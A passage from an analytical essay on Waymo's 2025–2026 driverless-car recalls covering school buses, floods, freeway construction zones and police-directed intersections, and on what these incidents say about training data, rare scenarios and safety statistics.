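NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

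None of the three explanations fits this incident well, because a person made the decisive mistake. The car's perception system may have been uncertain, but the car had stopped. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A model trained to imitate everyone on that street would have learned to pass it too, which is a reason to use a rule where the law is clear and drivers often break it.

According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, US regulators opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency stated that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix.

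That is worrying, but it is a poor measure of the fix because the period after the fix is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after it, 60 percent would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. A fair comparison would count incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix.

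### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes a defect that might cause a car on a faster road to slow for such water without stopping.

The car had detected only that the water might be impassable, because a camera shows the water's surface but not its depth. Stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would risk rear-end collisions. A car that could judge depth better might have stopped, but learning to judge depth would take recordings of floods, which are scarce.

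Waymo responded on the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In May 2026 it was still developing a final remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

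In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that swerves through a gap in the cones to avoid a lorry needs a different repair from one that does not recognise the cones as marking a construction zone, but the filing does not separate the two faults.

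Waymo's remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and made more remote help available. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, before the three incidents on 9 November.

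California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over intersections where people direct the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it. A car followed an officer's directions, but something briefly blocked the officer from view. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the last instruction still applied.

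### More data, a rule or a limit

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then drove on too early | Changed priorities in software |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected water, slowed, did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development in May |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Missed the zone or put other hazards first | Better recognition, changed priorities, lower speed, information on planned closures |
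| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Apparently 4,488 | Collided after an officer was hidden from view | Software update |

Every car with the same software has the same defect, so 11 incidents led to the recall of 4,488 vehicles. The number of vehicles recalled therefore does not measure how often the failures occurred.

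Waymo did not mention training data in its filings on school buses, flooding and freeway construction, and it left the form's field for the cause empty each time. It may well have used new training examples to improve recognition of construction zones, but it could also have changed the model or the threshold at which it reacts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training data for the Phoenix cars contained too few ramp-closure signs or whether the model learned little from plenty of them. Waymo could find out by searching its training recordings for such signs, much as Mobileye does with Meteor.

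Limiting where the cars drive is the quickest remedy, because engineers can do it before they understand the failure. The flood restrictions took less than a day, while the school-bus software took eight weeks. But a limit works only if the operator can predict where the hazard will be, and weather controls will not keep a car away from a burst water main on a dry day. A limit also stops the fleet from gaining experience in the situations it needs to learn to handle, so Waymo will have to find other ways to show that its cars can handle closed freeway lanes before they return.

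### Common objects in rare combinations

School buses and construction zones are common on American roads. If Waymo's cars fail to handle them properly after hundreds of millions of miles, a shortage of examples seems a poor explanation.

The usual reply is that common objects can appear in rare combinations. The Chinese column 具身研习社 (2026) makes this argument about the construction recall in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (roughly, "Why do world models for self-driving get stuck at roadworks?"). Situations covered in training can combine with a new speed, traffic flow or temporary sign on the road and produce a new failure. A car may have encountered thousands of cones, but few with a wide gap between them just as a lorry drifts towards it.

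The claim that an accident resulted from a rare combination of circumstances is hard to refute, because every event on a road is a rare combination when described in enough detail. The claim is informative only if the car would have coped had one of those circumstances been different. Engineers can test this by rebuilding the scene in a simulator and changing one detail at a time. If the car fails in most of the variations, the rare combination does not explain the accident.

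Repeated failures also suggest that a fault does not need an unusual scene to trigger it. The school-bus fault followed a single software release and produced at least 12 citations within two months, so rarity probably explains little about it. Rarity explains more about the collision with the hidden officer, which required an officer directing traffic, a car that had interpreted the instruction correctly and an obstruction at the wrong moment.

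If Waymo's fleet drove 4 million miles a week, its 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November amount to about one per 2 million miles, and the rate per freeway mile would be higher. A single car would rarely have such an incident, but Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars would have one about every five weeks. These incidents are therefore far more frequent than fatal crashes, and ordinary testing could encounter them.

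The 13 events in the spring also fell on only three days. Several cars with the same software probably met the same closures and made the same mistake. Seven recordings of the same gap in the cones are little more useful for training than one. 具身研习社 therefore suggests simulating variations of each real incident, such as different speeds and cone positions. Engineers would then test the repaired software on all the variations and check that it had not become too cautious elsewhere.

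That check matters because a repair can cause harm. The column describes research from Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which safety training improves a driving model in some scenarios and makes it worse in others. Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared when the company changed its prediction method, at least resembles this effect.

### How cases come to light

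Investigating a single accident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens. Before the Tempe crash, few people outside Uber would have guessed that a car could detect a pedestrian and take more than four seconds to forecast a collision. But investigators see only a small and unusual sample of cases.

Severity is one reason an accident gets investigated. Herzberg's death brought federal investigators to Tempe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before her death. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car had driven into a bollard in a bicycle lane.

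Visibility also affects which failures become known. The bus in Austin carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites a letter from the school district listing 19 documented incidents. NHTSA had opened its investigation the month before in response to a media report (Michigan Public, 2025). When a car fails to stop for a crossing guard, there may be no recording outside the company. School buses could therefore be prominent among known failures partly because they carry cameras.

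Some investigated events may not be software failures. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour can just stop for a child who appears 9 metres ahead, assuming its brakes respond in 0.3 seconds and slow it at 6 metres per second squared. At 40 kilometres per hour, it needs almost 14 metres. The car's speed before the child came into view may therefore matter more than how well it recognised the child. Investigators cannot tell from a case file how many other children the cars avoided by slowing down in time.

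Case reports can also include failures that crash rates leave out. Waymo reported no collisions from the early departures at school buses that led to its 2025 recall, or from the incidents in closed freeway lanes. These events therefore did not add to the crash counts Waymo used to compare its cars with human drivers, and the company could report 82 percent fewer injury crashes in the same year that California barred its cars from freeways.
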